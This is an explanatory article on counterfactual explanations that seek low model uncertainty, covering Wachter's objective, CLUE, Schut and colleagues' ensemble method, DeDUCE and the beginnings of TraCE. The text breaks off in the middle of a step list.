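# High-confidence counterfactual explanations: searching by model uncertainty and training models for it

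## Counterfactual explanations and a classifier's uncertainty

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision by a machine-learning model by describing a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. The idea comes from philosophy, and since 2017 researchers have applied it to automated decisions about loans, university places and diagnoses. Early methods looked for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Some later methods also require the model's prediction for the changed input to have low uncertainty. They search using either the uncertainty of an already trained model or, as in TraCE (Training Calibration-based Explainers, 2022), the uncertainty estimates of a model trained to produce them.

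In the standard example, a bank follows its model's output and refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, then tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people affected by automated decisions should receive such statements. Her application is the *query*, the same application with only the income changed is the *counterfactual*, and approval is the *target*, the output that the search aims for. The counterfactual is *valid* if the model approves it. For a batch of counterfactuals, validity is the share that reach their targets. *Closeness* measures how little the counterfactual differs from the query under some stated distance, so £45,000 is closer than £60,000. *Plausibility* measures how well the counterfactual fits the real data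 of the target class, here the applications of people who do get loans. An application from a 25-year-old who has spent thirty years with her employer might be valid and close, but it is implausible because no such person exists.

Wachter and colleagues wanted these statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They also noted that a counterfactual describes only what the model's output depends on, which may not match reality. For example, the bank's model may approve people at £45,000 whether or not they repay more often.

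### Searching for the closest point

Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues turned this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x'$ the counterfactual, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, $y'$ the target output and $d$ a distance. The squared term penalises missing the target, $d$ penalises moving away from the query, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In practice the search solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck in a poor local solution. The other results can serve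 as alternative explanations.

For $d$ they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies across the data, and adding up the results. A change of £1,000 then adds little to $d$ if incomes vary a lot. A sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to understand. One of their tests used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race, which exposed a bias that nobody could have found by reading the network's 941 weights.

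This search finds counterfactuals at the edge of the target class. A two-class network computes a score and converts it into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the inputs with that score form the decision boundary. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the 2017 objective with an explicit target score $s$, which is 0 for a counterfactual that should reach probability 0.5. Once $x'$ is on the boundary, any further step makes the objective worse, because it adds distance and moves the score away from its target. Requiring only a change of class has much the same effect, because the nearest point of another class always lies just across the boundary.

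For a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, the shortest step that reaches the target score is

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\;w$$

and its length grows in proportion to the gap between the present score and $s$. Suppose the applicant's score is −1, which means a 27% probability of approval. Compared with the step that takes her to 50%, the step to 90% (a score of about 2.2) is 3.2 times as long, and the step to 99% (a score of about 4.6) is 5.6 times as long. So the bank can ask for more confidence simply by raising $s$, and the applicant pays for it in distance. Real networks are not linear, and for them the price has to come from experiments.

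### The same formula produces adversarial examples

Four years before the loan case, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed nearly the same problem for images. The aim there is to find the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier assign it a chosen label $l$, and the method is to minimise

$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\;l)$$

while every pixel stays within its permitted range. The results are *adversarial examples*: inputs with slight alterations, usually ones that a person would not find meaningful, that the network gets wrong. The two formulas match part for part. The size of $r$ is the distance from the query, the loss is the penalty for missing the target, and $c$ does the work of $\lambda$ from the other side of the sum.

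Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, defined both as solutions to the same problem, which is to minimise $d(x,x')$ subject to the model giving $x'$ the target class. For linear scores, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that Wachter and colleagues' 2017 search, with a target score of 0 and a suitable $\lambda$, returns the same point as DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers.

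Adversarial examples can occur in loan applications too. Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), imagines an applicant who gets her loan by listing two more pets on the form than she owns. A search that minimises distance could return two extra pets as readily as a higher income, even if philosophers can distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example.

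Wachter and colleagues partly blame the distance functions, since most attacks make tiny changes to many pixels. This cannot be the full explanation because, as Browne and Swift point out, attacks that alter a single pixel also work. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that for a counterfactual, coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the query. This requires the counterfactual to be plausible, but the formula has no term for plausibility.

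One way to add such a term is to use a second model that has learned what the data look like, often an autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a short code made of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code (Michelucci, 2022, *An Introduction to Autoencoders*). Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt version. The space of possible codes is called the *latent space*. Because the code is much smaller than the input, it can hold only what matters most for rebuilding ordinary data. *The Physics of Machine Learning* (2021) compares the encoder to a program that makes a zip file, and adds that the decoder rebuilds inputs with unusual features poorly. A counterfactual search can adjust the code, rather than the pixels or the entries on a form, and then decode the result, which keeps the counterfactual close to the kind of thing the decoder produces.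 Even so, Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one such method, C-CHVAE, solves the same problem as an attack that works in latent space, provided that both use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE may change every feature.

### Confidence and calibration

The alternative is to do without a second model and use the classifier's own *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the target class at the counterfactual. How much that number is worth depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency with which predictions are right. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 of them should be correct, in the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap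 in each bin between the share of correct predictions and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident, some of them badly. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that more recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of these, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number, reduced it to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, though, temperature scaling made another recent network, EVA, less well calibrated.

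Calibration is an average over inputs like those in the test data, but a counterfactual search selects inputs for the outputs they produce and may end up at points unlike anything in the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from ReLU units, a very common design, almost always give high confidence far away from their training data. A confidence of 99% from such a network is therefore weak evidence that the counterfactual resembles a real case.

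### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single probability also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise, or from classes that overlap in the data. For example, two loan applicants may submit identical forms, but one repays and the other defaults. A million more such forms would not help the bank tell them apart. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, as when the bank has rarely lent to anyone like the applicant. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates both with a coin. More tosses give a better estimate of the coin's bias, which reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the next toss remains unpredictable because that uncertainty is aleatoric.

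The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can change with the features a model uses. If the form also asked about savings, the two applicants might no longer look identical, and some of the aleatoric uncertainty would disappear. Epistemic uncertainty would often rise, since a model with more features needs more data. For reasons like this, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

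To estimate the two amounts, researchers often use an *ensemble*: several models trained for the same task, whose predictions they average and compare. The unit of measurement is Shannon entropy, which for a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when every class is equally likely. For an ensemble of $M$ models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ at the same input, the formulas are

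$$\text{total}=H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Bigr),\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad \text{epistemic}=\text{total}-\text{aleatoric}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the members' individual entropies. Disagreement between members raises the total but is not counted in the aleatoric part, so the difference between the two measures how much of the total comes from disagreement.

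An example with two models and two classes illustrates this. If both models give 50/50, the average is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Each model's own entropy is also 0.693, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives 100/0 and the other 0/100, the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Most pairs have some of both. For example, 90/10 and 50/50 give a total of 0.611, of which 0.509 is aleatoric and 0.102 epistemic. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) uses similar cases to argue that the total alone cannot characterise a prediction.

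Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticize these formulas in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A belief spread evenly over every possible probability from 0 to 1, the usual picture of knowing nothing, gets an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.193, though one would expect it to have the highest possible value. Two models that flatly contradict each other get 0.693. They also object that the aleatoric figure depends on the members' current predictions, so a shortage of data distorts it as well. Because training networks takes a lot of computation, an ensemble rarely has more than five to ten members, so its estimate of disagreement is coarse. The split is still standard practice according to *probly* (2026), which lists measures based on variance and on distance among the proposed replacements.

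### Why search where uncertainty is low

Researchers search for counterfactuals about which the model has little epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty in the hope that these will be both typical and unambiguous. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. The members of an ensemble should agree near the training data and diverge away from it, so inputs with low epistemic uncertainty should look like real ones. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes overlap, so inputs with little of it should clearly belong to one class. In their example, a search has to turn a handwritten 9 into a 4. It could produce a shape that resembles no normal 4, which low epistemic uncertainty should rule out, or a digit that could pass for either number, which low aleatoric uncertainty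 should rule out.

By Bayes' rule, the density of an input $x'$ among real members of the target class $y'$ is proportional to $p(y'\mid x')\,p(x')$, the probability of the target given that input times how common such inputs are. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y'\mid x')$ but not $p(x')$, and Schut and colleagues use low epistemic uncertainty as a proxy for $p(x')$.

The disagreement over how to split total uncertainty matters less here. Total entropy is near zero only when every ensemble member puts almost all its probability on the same class, and both parts are then small under the entropy formulas. But the members may agree for a bad reason. Sokol and colleagues note that a linear classifier becomes more certain the farther a point lies from the boundary, even where there are no data. An ensemble of similar linear classifiers would unanimously approve an applicant with an income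 of ten million pounds, with almost no uncertainty of either kind, although the bank had never seen a similar application.

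## The first searches guided by uncertainty, 2019 to 2021

The first methods that aimed for plausible counterfactuals judged plausibility with a second model, usually an autoencoder. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else may raise the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly typical of houses in general, because only one feature has changed, but it is not typical of houses above £500,000, which usually also have more floor space.

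Their remedy is to pull the search towards typical members of another class. An encoder turns the training examples into codes. For each class, the method takes the $K$ examples whose codes are nearest to the query's code and averages them, which gives a *prototype* of the class. It then adds this term to the loss:

$$\theta\,\lVert \mathrm{ENC}(x')-\mathrm{proto}_j\rVert_2^2$$

Here ENC is the encoder, $\theta$ is a weight, and $j$ is the class with the nearest prototype, excluding the query's own class. The other loss terms penalise large changes and a failure to change class, and an optional term penalises inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Van Looveren and Klaise tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The prototype term cut the average search time from 13.1 seconds to 3.1, and the counterfactuals looked more like real digits, though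 they changed more of the image.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, moved the search itself into latent space. Their algorithm, REVISE, looks for a code $z$ that a decoder $G$ turns into a suitable input:

$$\min_{z}\;\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises missing the target. The algorithm starts from the query's code and takes small steps until the classifier changes its decision. The decoder produces every candidate, which should keep it realistic, but decoders make mistakes. Joshi and colleagues point out a contradiction in one of their counterfactuals for a credit-card client, where the most recent bill was 2,060 but the largest bill over the last six months was 1,549.

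### CLUE and uncertainty without a target

REVISE stops as soon as the decision changes, however unsure the classifier is at that point. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, kept the latent search and made certainty its goal. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), is for inputs about which a model is unsure, and it looks for the smallest realistic change that would make the model sure. In their main experiments with classifiers it minimises

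$$H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid G(z))\bigr)+\lambda_x\,\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_1$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction and the second term adds up the absolute changes to the features. The model is usually a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over many sets of weights, much like an ensemble's. The decoder belongs to a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new examples from random codes. CLUE starts at the query's code and follows the gradient of the whole expression, through the network and the decoder, for at most 35 steps.

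CLUE's formula is the same as REVISE's, except that entropy replaces the loss for missing the target. Entropy is low whichever class the model is sure of, so CLUE has no target class. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 45% probability of approval. CLUE may return a similar application that the model would almost certainly approve, or one that it would almost certainly refuse. Either would help a data scientist see which entries make the case ambiguous, but only the first would help the applicant.

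Antorán and colleagues also showed why they did not search over pixels directly. They took an ambiguous digit and changed it by a single step in the direction that lowers the network's uncertainty fastest. The result looked like the original digit with added noise, but the network was now confident about it. An adversarial example can therefore fool a model's uncertainty estimate as well as its choice of class.

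The CLUE paper tested whether the method's changes remove real ambiguity, using data for which the true probabilities are known. A generative model, trained on a real dataset and treated as the truth, produced artificial data for training a new Bayesian network and a new autoencoder for CLUE. The generative model's probabilities were then used to check whether each counterfactual was less ambiguous than the original input. A change that only exploits a weakness of the network should fail this test.

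Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with a single gradient step and with a method that masks features and fills them in again. They ran ten tests, covering both types of uncertainty on five datasets, with a score that combined the uncertainty removed and the distance moved. CLUE did best on four tests and tied on a fifth. It clearly won on MNIST, which has 784 features, but the masking method did better on the law-school data, which has four. When plausibility under the generative model replaced distance in the score, CLUE did best on six tests and tied on a seventh. Both the generative model and CLUE's decoder were variational autoencoders, which may have favoured CLUE, although they report similar results on real data.

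The CLUE paper also reports a user study with graduate students in machine learning. Participants saw a case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Ten people took each version of the survey. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, 62% when other people had chosen it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from a gradient step. So CLUE helped people predict the model's uncertainty, but the study did not ask them about real defendants or law students.

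CLUE's results also depend on the autoencoder. When the autoencoder was small, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the network much more certain about it, even before any search. The autoencoder had smoothed away details it could not reproduce, and their loss then became part of CLUE's explanation. Larger autoencoders preserved more of the original uncertainty, and their counterfactuals reached the same level of certainty with smaller changes.

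### Several answers, or one quick step

An ambiguous digit can often become clear in more than one way, but a single run of CLUE returns only one. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) starts the search from many points and confines it to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the query's code. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the code back to the surface. An unclear 7 might then yield both a clear 7 and a clear 9. Ley and colleagues note that without the ball, the search could move far enough to find a confident example of any digit.

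They tried balls with radii from 0.5 to 3.5 on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set. Larger balls gave counterfactuals that were less uncertain but farther from the original image. In the smallest balls, almost every solution lay on the surface, so the radius limited how far the search could go and how certain the counterfactual could be.

Many of the counterfactuals found from separate starting points are near-duplicates. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller therefore also search for several counterfactuals together and reward differences between them. This version, ∇-CLUE, reaches the same diversity with fewer counterfactuals and little loss of certainty.

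The same paper introduces GLAM-CLUE (GLobal AMortised CLUE), which replaces the search with a learned step. For uncertain 4s, for example, it learns one shift $\theta$ in latent space that should turn any of them into a clear 4. Training minimises

$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\;\min_{x\in X}\;\lVert G(z+\theta)-x\rVert_2^2$$

where $Z$ holds the codes of the uncertain 4s and $X$ holds 4s about which the classifier is certain. The first term keeps the shift short, and the second draws each shifted digit towards its nearest neighbour in $X$. The classifier's uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only beforehand, when it sorts the examples into the two groups.

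Once trained, GLAM-CLUE takes 0.024 seconds per digit, almost 200 times faster than CLUE's 4.68. Training took 17.6 seconds, which is less than the time saved over four digits. But the versions that performed best were trained on counterfactuals that CLUE had already produced, and those take time to compute. The classifier labelled 98% of GLAM-CLUE's results as 4s, compared with 87% of CLUE's, because GLAM-CLUE is designed to produce clear 4s, while CLUE's search can end at any digit. However, GLAM-CLUE applies the same shift in latent space to every uncertain 4, whatever made it ambiguous.

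### Dropping the second model

Schut and colleagues returned to counterfactuals with a chosen target and removed the autoencoder. They argue that a second model takes work to build and maintain, is poorly suited to some data, and passes its faults on to the counterfactuals. For example, a variational autoencoder can produce blurred images. Based on their Bayes' rule argument, they search for inputs with a high probability of the target and low epistemic uncertainty.

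They start from the 2017 objective of Wachter and colleagues and replace its distance term with a measure $h(x')$ of how hard the counterfactual is to interpret:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda\le\Lambda}\;\lambda\,\ell(f,x',y')+h(x')$$

For $h$ they use the ensemble's total uncertainty, measured by entropy. For $\ell$ they use the cross-entropy, $-\ln p(y'\mid x')$, which is 0 when the target has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. They then argue that $h$ is redundant. Their Proposition 1 is

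$$\arg\min_{x'}\ell(f,x',y')\;\in\;\arg\min_{x'}h(x')$$

An input that minimises the cross-entropy also minimises the total uncertainty. Cross-entropy cannot be lower than 0, and it reaches 0 only when the target has probability 1. The entropy of that prediction is also 0, the lowest value it can have. Schut and colleagues therefore drop $h$ and minimise the cross-entropy alone, which means raising the target's probability. This leaves no weight $\lambda$ to tune and no distance term.

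### What the proposition proves

The proof also assumes that the classifier gives every class a probability above zero at every input. This is true of networks with a softmax output, the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities. But the target's probability then never reaches exactly 1, so the minimum that the proof describes does not exist. The proposition holds only in the limit, where the entropy approaches 0 as the target's probability approaches 1.

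Short of that limit, cross-entropy and entropy can disagree. Suppose the target is a 4. An image with a probability of 0.5 of being a 4 and 0.5 of being a 9 has an entropy of 0.69. An image with a probability of 0.55 of being a 4, and the rest split equally among five other digits, has a lower cross-entropy but a higher entropy, 1.41. The two also disagree during the search for a counterfactual. With two classes, a search that starts at a target probability of 1% must pass through 50%, where uncertainty is highest.

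In practice, the confidence threshold limits the uncertainty, which the proposition cannot do. Schut and colleagues continue the search until the ensemble's average probability for the target class passes 0.99, though a user could set a different threshold. At 0.99, the total uncertainty is at most 0.056 with two classes, out of a possible 0.69, and at most 0.078 with ten classes, out of a possible 2.30.

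The threshold also limits how much the ensemble's members can disagree. For MNIST the ensemble has 50 networks, and their average cannot reach 0.99 if any one of them gives the target a probability below 0.5, even if the other 49 give it 1. In general, for a threshold $\gamma$, the shortfalls of all $M$ members from 1 can add up to at most $M(1-\gamma)$. Schut and colleagues use an ensemble of 20 for tabular data, which allows a total shortfall of 0.2, so no member can go below 0.8.

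But the threshold does not determine what kind of uncertainty remains. In a two-class problem, if all 50 networks give one class a probability of 0.99, the remaining uncertainty of 0.056 is all aleatoric. If 49 give it a probability of 1 and one gives it 0.5, the total is the same, but about three quarters of it is epistemic.

The proposition does not refer to real data, and it is equally true of a single network, including the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues found to be confident far from their training data. JuliaTrustworthyAI, which publishes software for counterfactual explanations, describes the resulting counterfactuals in its documentation as realistic "by construction". This claim is too strong, because they can be realistic only if the ensemble is unsure wherever real data are absent, and that depends on the ensemble.

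Schut and colleagues tested this by comparing real breast-cancer records with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A single ordinary network was about as certain of the random numbers as of the records, while an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained networks was clearly less certain of the random numbers. This is good evidence that the ensemble helps. But random numbers are an easy case, because a counterfactual search specifically selects inputs that make the networks confident.

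### The greedy search

With no distance term in the objective, closeness has to come from the way the algorithm moves. Schut and colleagues adapted the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a method for making adversarial examples that changes one feature at a time. Each round of their version has these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the average cross-entropy of the ensemble's members with respect to every feature.
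2. Choose the feature with the largest gradient, leaving out any that have already had their maximum number of changes.
3. Move that feature by a fixed amount $\delta$ and keep it within its permitted range.
4. Stop if the average probability of the target has passed the threshold, or if the rounds have run out.

The search is greedy because each round makes the change that looks best at that moment. It tends to alter few features, since it never spreads a small change over all of them. A user can lock a feature, such as the location of a house, so that the search does not change it.

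Step 1 averages the members' losses, whereas the stopping rule averages their probabilities. The gradient of $-\ln p_m$ is the gradient of $p_m$ divided by $-p_m$, so if two members' probabilities are equally sensitive to the feature, a member that gives the target a probability of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one that gives it a probability of 1. The search therefore gives more weight to members that assign the target a low probability.

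For MNIST, pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\delta$ is 0.2, and each pixel may change up to five times, which is enough to turn black into white. The limit of 3,920 rounds is enough to change all 784 pixels five times each. Each network has three layers. For the tabular data, the limit is 150 rounds and $\delta$ varies by feature.

The networks also undergo *adversarial training*. After each ordinary batch of training images, they train on a batch that includes correctly labeled adversarial examples. For MNIST, these examples change each pixel by up to 0.15, enough to fool an ordinary trained classifier about 90% of the time without changing which digit a person would see. Schut and colleagues use adversarial training because earlier work had found that it improves uncertainty estimates, and because it discourages networks from relying on patterns that look like noise to people. In their example,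 the gradient of an adversarially trained network follows the strokes of the digit more closely than an ordinary network's does. Later researchers made adversarial training the main way of getting plausible counterfactuals.

The published pseudocode contains what is almost certainly a sign error. It writes the update of feature $i$ as

$$x'_i\leftarrow x'_i+\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss. To first order, this step changes the loss by $+\delta\,|g_i|$. It makes the target less likely, so the formula needs a minus sign. The pseudocode also chooses the largest gradient without taking its absolute value. As long as any gradient is positive, that rule would move every chosen pixel in the same direction, yet the published counterfactuals both add and erase strokes.

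Other descriptions support this reading. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as picking the pixel that matters most for reducing the loss. Its own pseudocode ranks pixels by absolute value, though it repeats the plus sign. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* documents an independent version of the rule as JSMADescent. Schut and colleagues also show counterfactuals that resemble their targets, which a search that moved away from the target would not have produced. The error is therefore probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who implements the method from the paper has to correct it.

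### Measuring plausibility with autoencoders

Schut and colleagues needed a way to score plausibility, and they took one from Van Looveren and Klaise, who had proposed two. Both use autoencoders that have seen only one class. An autoencoder trained only on 4s should rebuild a 4 well and a 9 badly. If $\mathrm{AE}_{y'}$ is the autoencoder for the target class and $\mathrm{AE}_{y}$ the one for the query's class, the first score is

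$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{y}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A score below 1 means that the target's autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better than the original class's autoencoder does. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's examples, a 5 that their classifier had come to read as a 3 still looked like a 5 and scored 1.81. A more convincing change, from the same 5 to a 6, scored 1.04.

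Because IM1 is a ratio, an image with reconstruction errors of 50 and 100 gets the same score as one with errors of 0.5 and 1, even though both autoencoders reconstruct the first image poorly. A low score is therefore better evidence that the counterfactual has moved towards the target class than that it looks like real data.

The second score compares the target's autoencoder with one trained on all classes:

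$$\mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x')-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

Low values are again supposed to be better. Schut and colleagues checked both scores by comparing real MNIST digits of the target class, which are as plausible as a counterfactual could be, with random images from EMNIST. EMNIST is a related collection that also contains handwritten letters. IM1 differed significantly between the two sets, but IM2 did not, so they rejected IM2. This may be because IM2's formula compares two reconstructions with each other and never with the image, so an image that both autoencoders rebuild wrongly in the same way gets a good score. The check also weakens some of the original evidence for prototypes, because Van Looveren and Klaise had cited a 34% improvement in IM2 on MNIST as support for using them.

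### Results on digits and tables

Schut and colleagues compared their method with JSMA and with the prototype method on MNIST and two tabular datasets. One contains measurements of breast tumours, which the classifier labels benign or malignant. The other describes suburbs of Boston, which the classifier labels by whether the median house price is above or below the middle of the range. For each dataset, they explained 100 test cases and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the average scores, with closeness measured by the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Lower is better for both scores.

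| Data | Score | JSMA attack | Prototype method | Uncertainty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IM1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | $L_1$ distance | 14.4 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | IM1 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer | $L_1$ distance | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | IM1 | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| Boston housing | $L_1$ distance | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

The uncertainty method has the best IM1 score on all three datasets. On MNIST, it stays about a fifth closer to the query than the prototype method does, but moves 2.7 times as far as the attack. On the two tabular datasets, it moves about twice as far as either of the other methods. One would expect larger distances from a search that continues until it reaches 99% confidence, although adversarial training also contributes to them.

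The average score of 0.98 on MNIST means that the autoencoder for the target digit rebuilt the counterfactuals hardly better than the autoencoder for the original digit. This fits the images, in which the search adds and removes the right strokes, for example closing the top of a 4 to make a 9, but leaves them rougher than real handwriting because it changes single pixels. Schut and colleagues regard this roughness as acceptable for an explanation. They drew the targets from a list that leaves out the hardest changes, such as turning a 6 into a 2, so the averages describe relatively favourable cases.

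The prototype method's scores are harder to interpret. JSMA is not designed to produce realistic counterfactuals, yet it matches the prototype method on MNIST and scores far better on both tabular datasets. Either IM1 is a poor measure for these datasets or the prototype method was not working properly in this comparison.

For breast cancer, Schut and colleagues measured an IM1 score of 2.81 for the prototype method, whereas Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94 for the same version of it. To find the cause, Schut and colleagues used the original software, scaled the data in the same way, matched the settings, and inspected the counterfactuals by eye. The original test had used only 19 cases, so they repeated theirs with 19, but still could not reproduce the result. On MNIST, their score for the prototype method was lower than the original paper's, at 1.12 compared with 1.21.

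They noticed that its digits looked less realistic than the published ones. They suggest this is because they assigned each query a random target, whereas Van Looveren and Klaise let the method move to whichever class was easiest. That cannot explain the breast-cancer result, because with two classes each query has only one possible target.

If the original 0.94 is right, the uncertainty method's 0.89 is no clear improvement, and Schut and colleagues say the two do not differ significantly. The uncertainty method's advantage over the prototype method on breast cancer therefore depends on a result that nobody has reconciled with the original. The distances for the tables may not be comparable either. Schut and colleagues scaled features from 0 to 1 for their own method and JSMA, but gave the prototype method features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its distances are comparable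 with the others only if they were converted to the same scale. The comparison with JSMA has neither problem. It supports the more limited conclusion that the uncertainty method moves counterfactuals closer to the target class than JSMA does, but two to three times as far from the starting input.

### How many networks the search needs

Schut and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble on MNIST, with and without adversarial training. IM1 improved up to about ten networks and then levelled off, which they suggest happened because the uncertainty estimates had stopped improving. Most of the 50 networks in the main experiment therefore probably added computation without making the counterfactuals more plausible. Adversarial training improved IM1 further, but its counterfactuals changed more of the image.

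Even ten networks require a lot of computation if each is large. DeDUCE (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty-based Counterfactual Explanations), the method of Höltgen and colleagues, needs only one. It works with residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, and requires them to be trained with spectral normalisation, which keeps the network's internal features from changing too abruptly when the input changes and helps keep different inputs distinguishable. After training, DeDUCE fits a bell-shaped distribution to the internal features of each class. An input whose features have a low density under these distributions is unlike the training data, so DeDUCE uses low density as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

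DeDUCE's search again changes one pixel at a time. It combines the gradient of the cross-entropy with the gradient of the log density for the target class, dividing each by the current size of its term so that neither dominates. The density term brings back the separate measure of familiarity that Proposition 1 had seemed to make unnecessary. The search stops as soon as the target class's probability exceeds 50%, because Höltgen and colleagues wanted counterfactuals for debugging, which should lie just across the decision boundary.

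On MNIST, DeDUCE's counterfactuals were much closer to the queries than those of the prototype method, REVISE or JSMA, and about as realistic. Höltgen and colleagues measured realism by how closely a separate image generator could reproduce each counterfactual. They left out the ensemble method of Schut and colleagues because it cannot run on a single residual network, so their experiment does not show how much raising confidence from 50% to 99% would improve realism.

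## How TraCE trains a model and searches for confident counterfactuals

The searches of 2019 to 2021 mostly measured uncertainty by comparing the members of an ensemble or averaging over a network's possible weights. TraCE trains a second network beside the predictor, used only to estimate how far off the predictor may be. Its developers, led by Jayaraman Thiagarajan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worked toward this design first with models that predict numbers and then with a classifier for skin lesions, before building TraCE for chest X-rays.

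### Learning to predict with intervals

A *prediction interval* is a range around a prediction that should contain the true value with a stated frequency. Suppose a model estimates patients' ages from their X-rays and gives each patient a 90% interval, such as 52 to 64. If the intervals are calibrated, about 90 patients in 100 have a true age inside their interval. Researchers usually check calibration after training, but *Learn-By-Calibrating* (Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan, 2019) made it the training objective.

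Their method uses two networks. The predictor outputs an estimate $\hat y$, and the interval estimator outputs a half-width $\delta$, so the interval runs from $\hat y-\delta$ to $\hat y+\delta$. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the predictor fixed, and adjust the interval estimator until the intervals contain the true values as often as they should.
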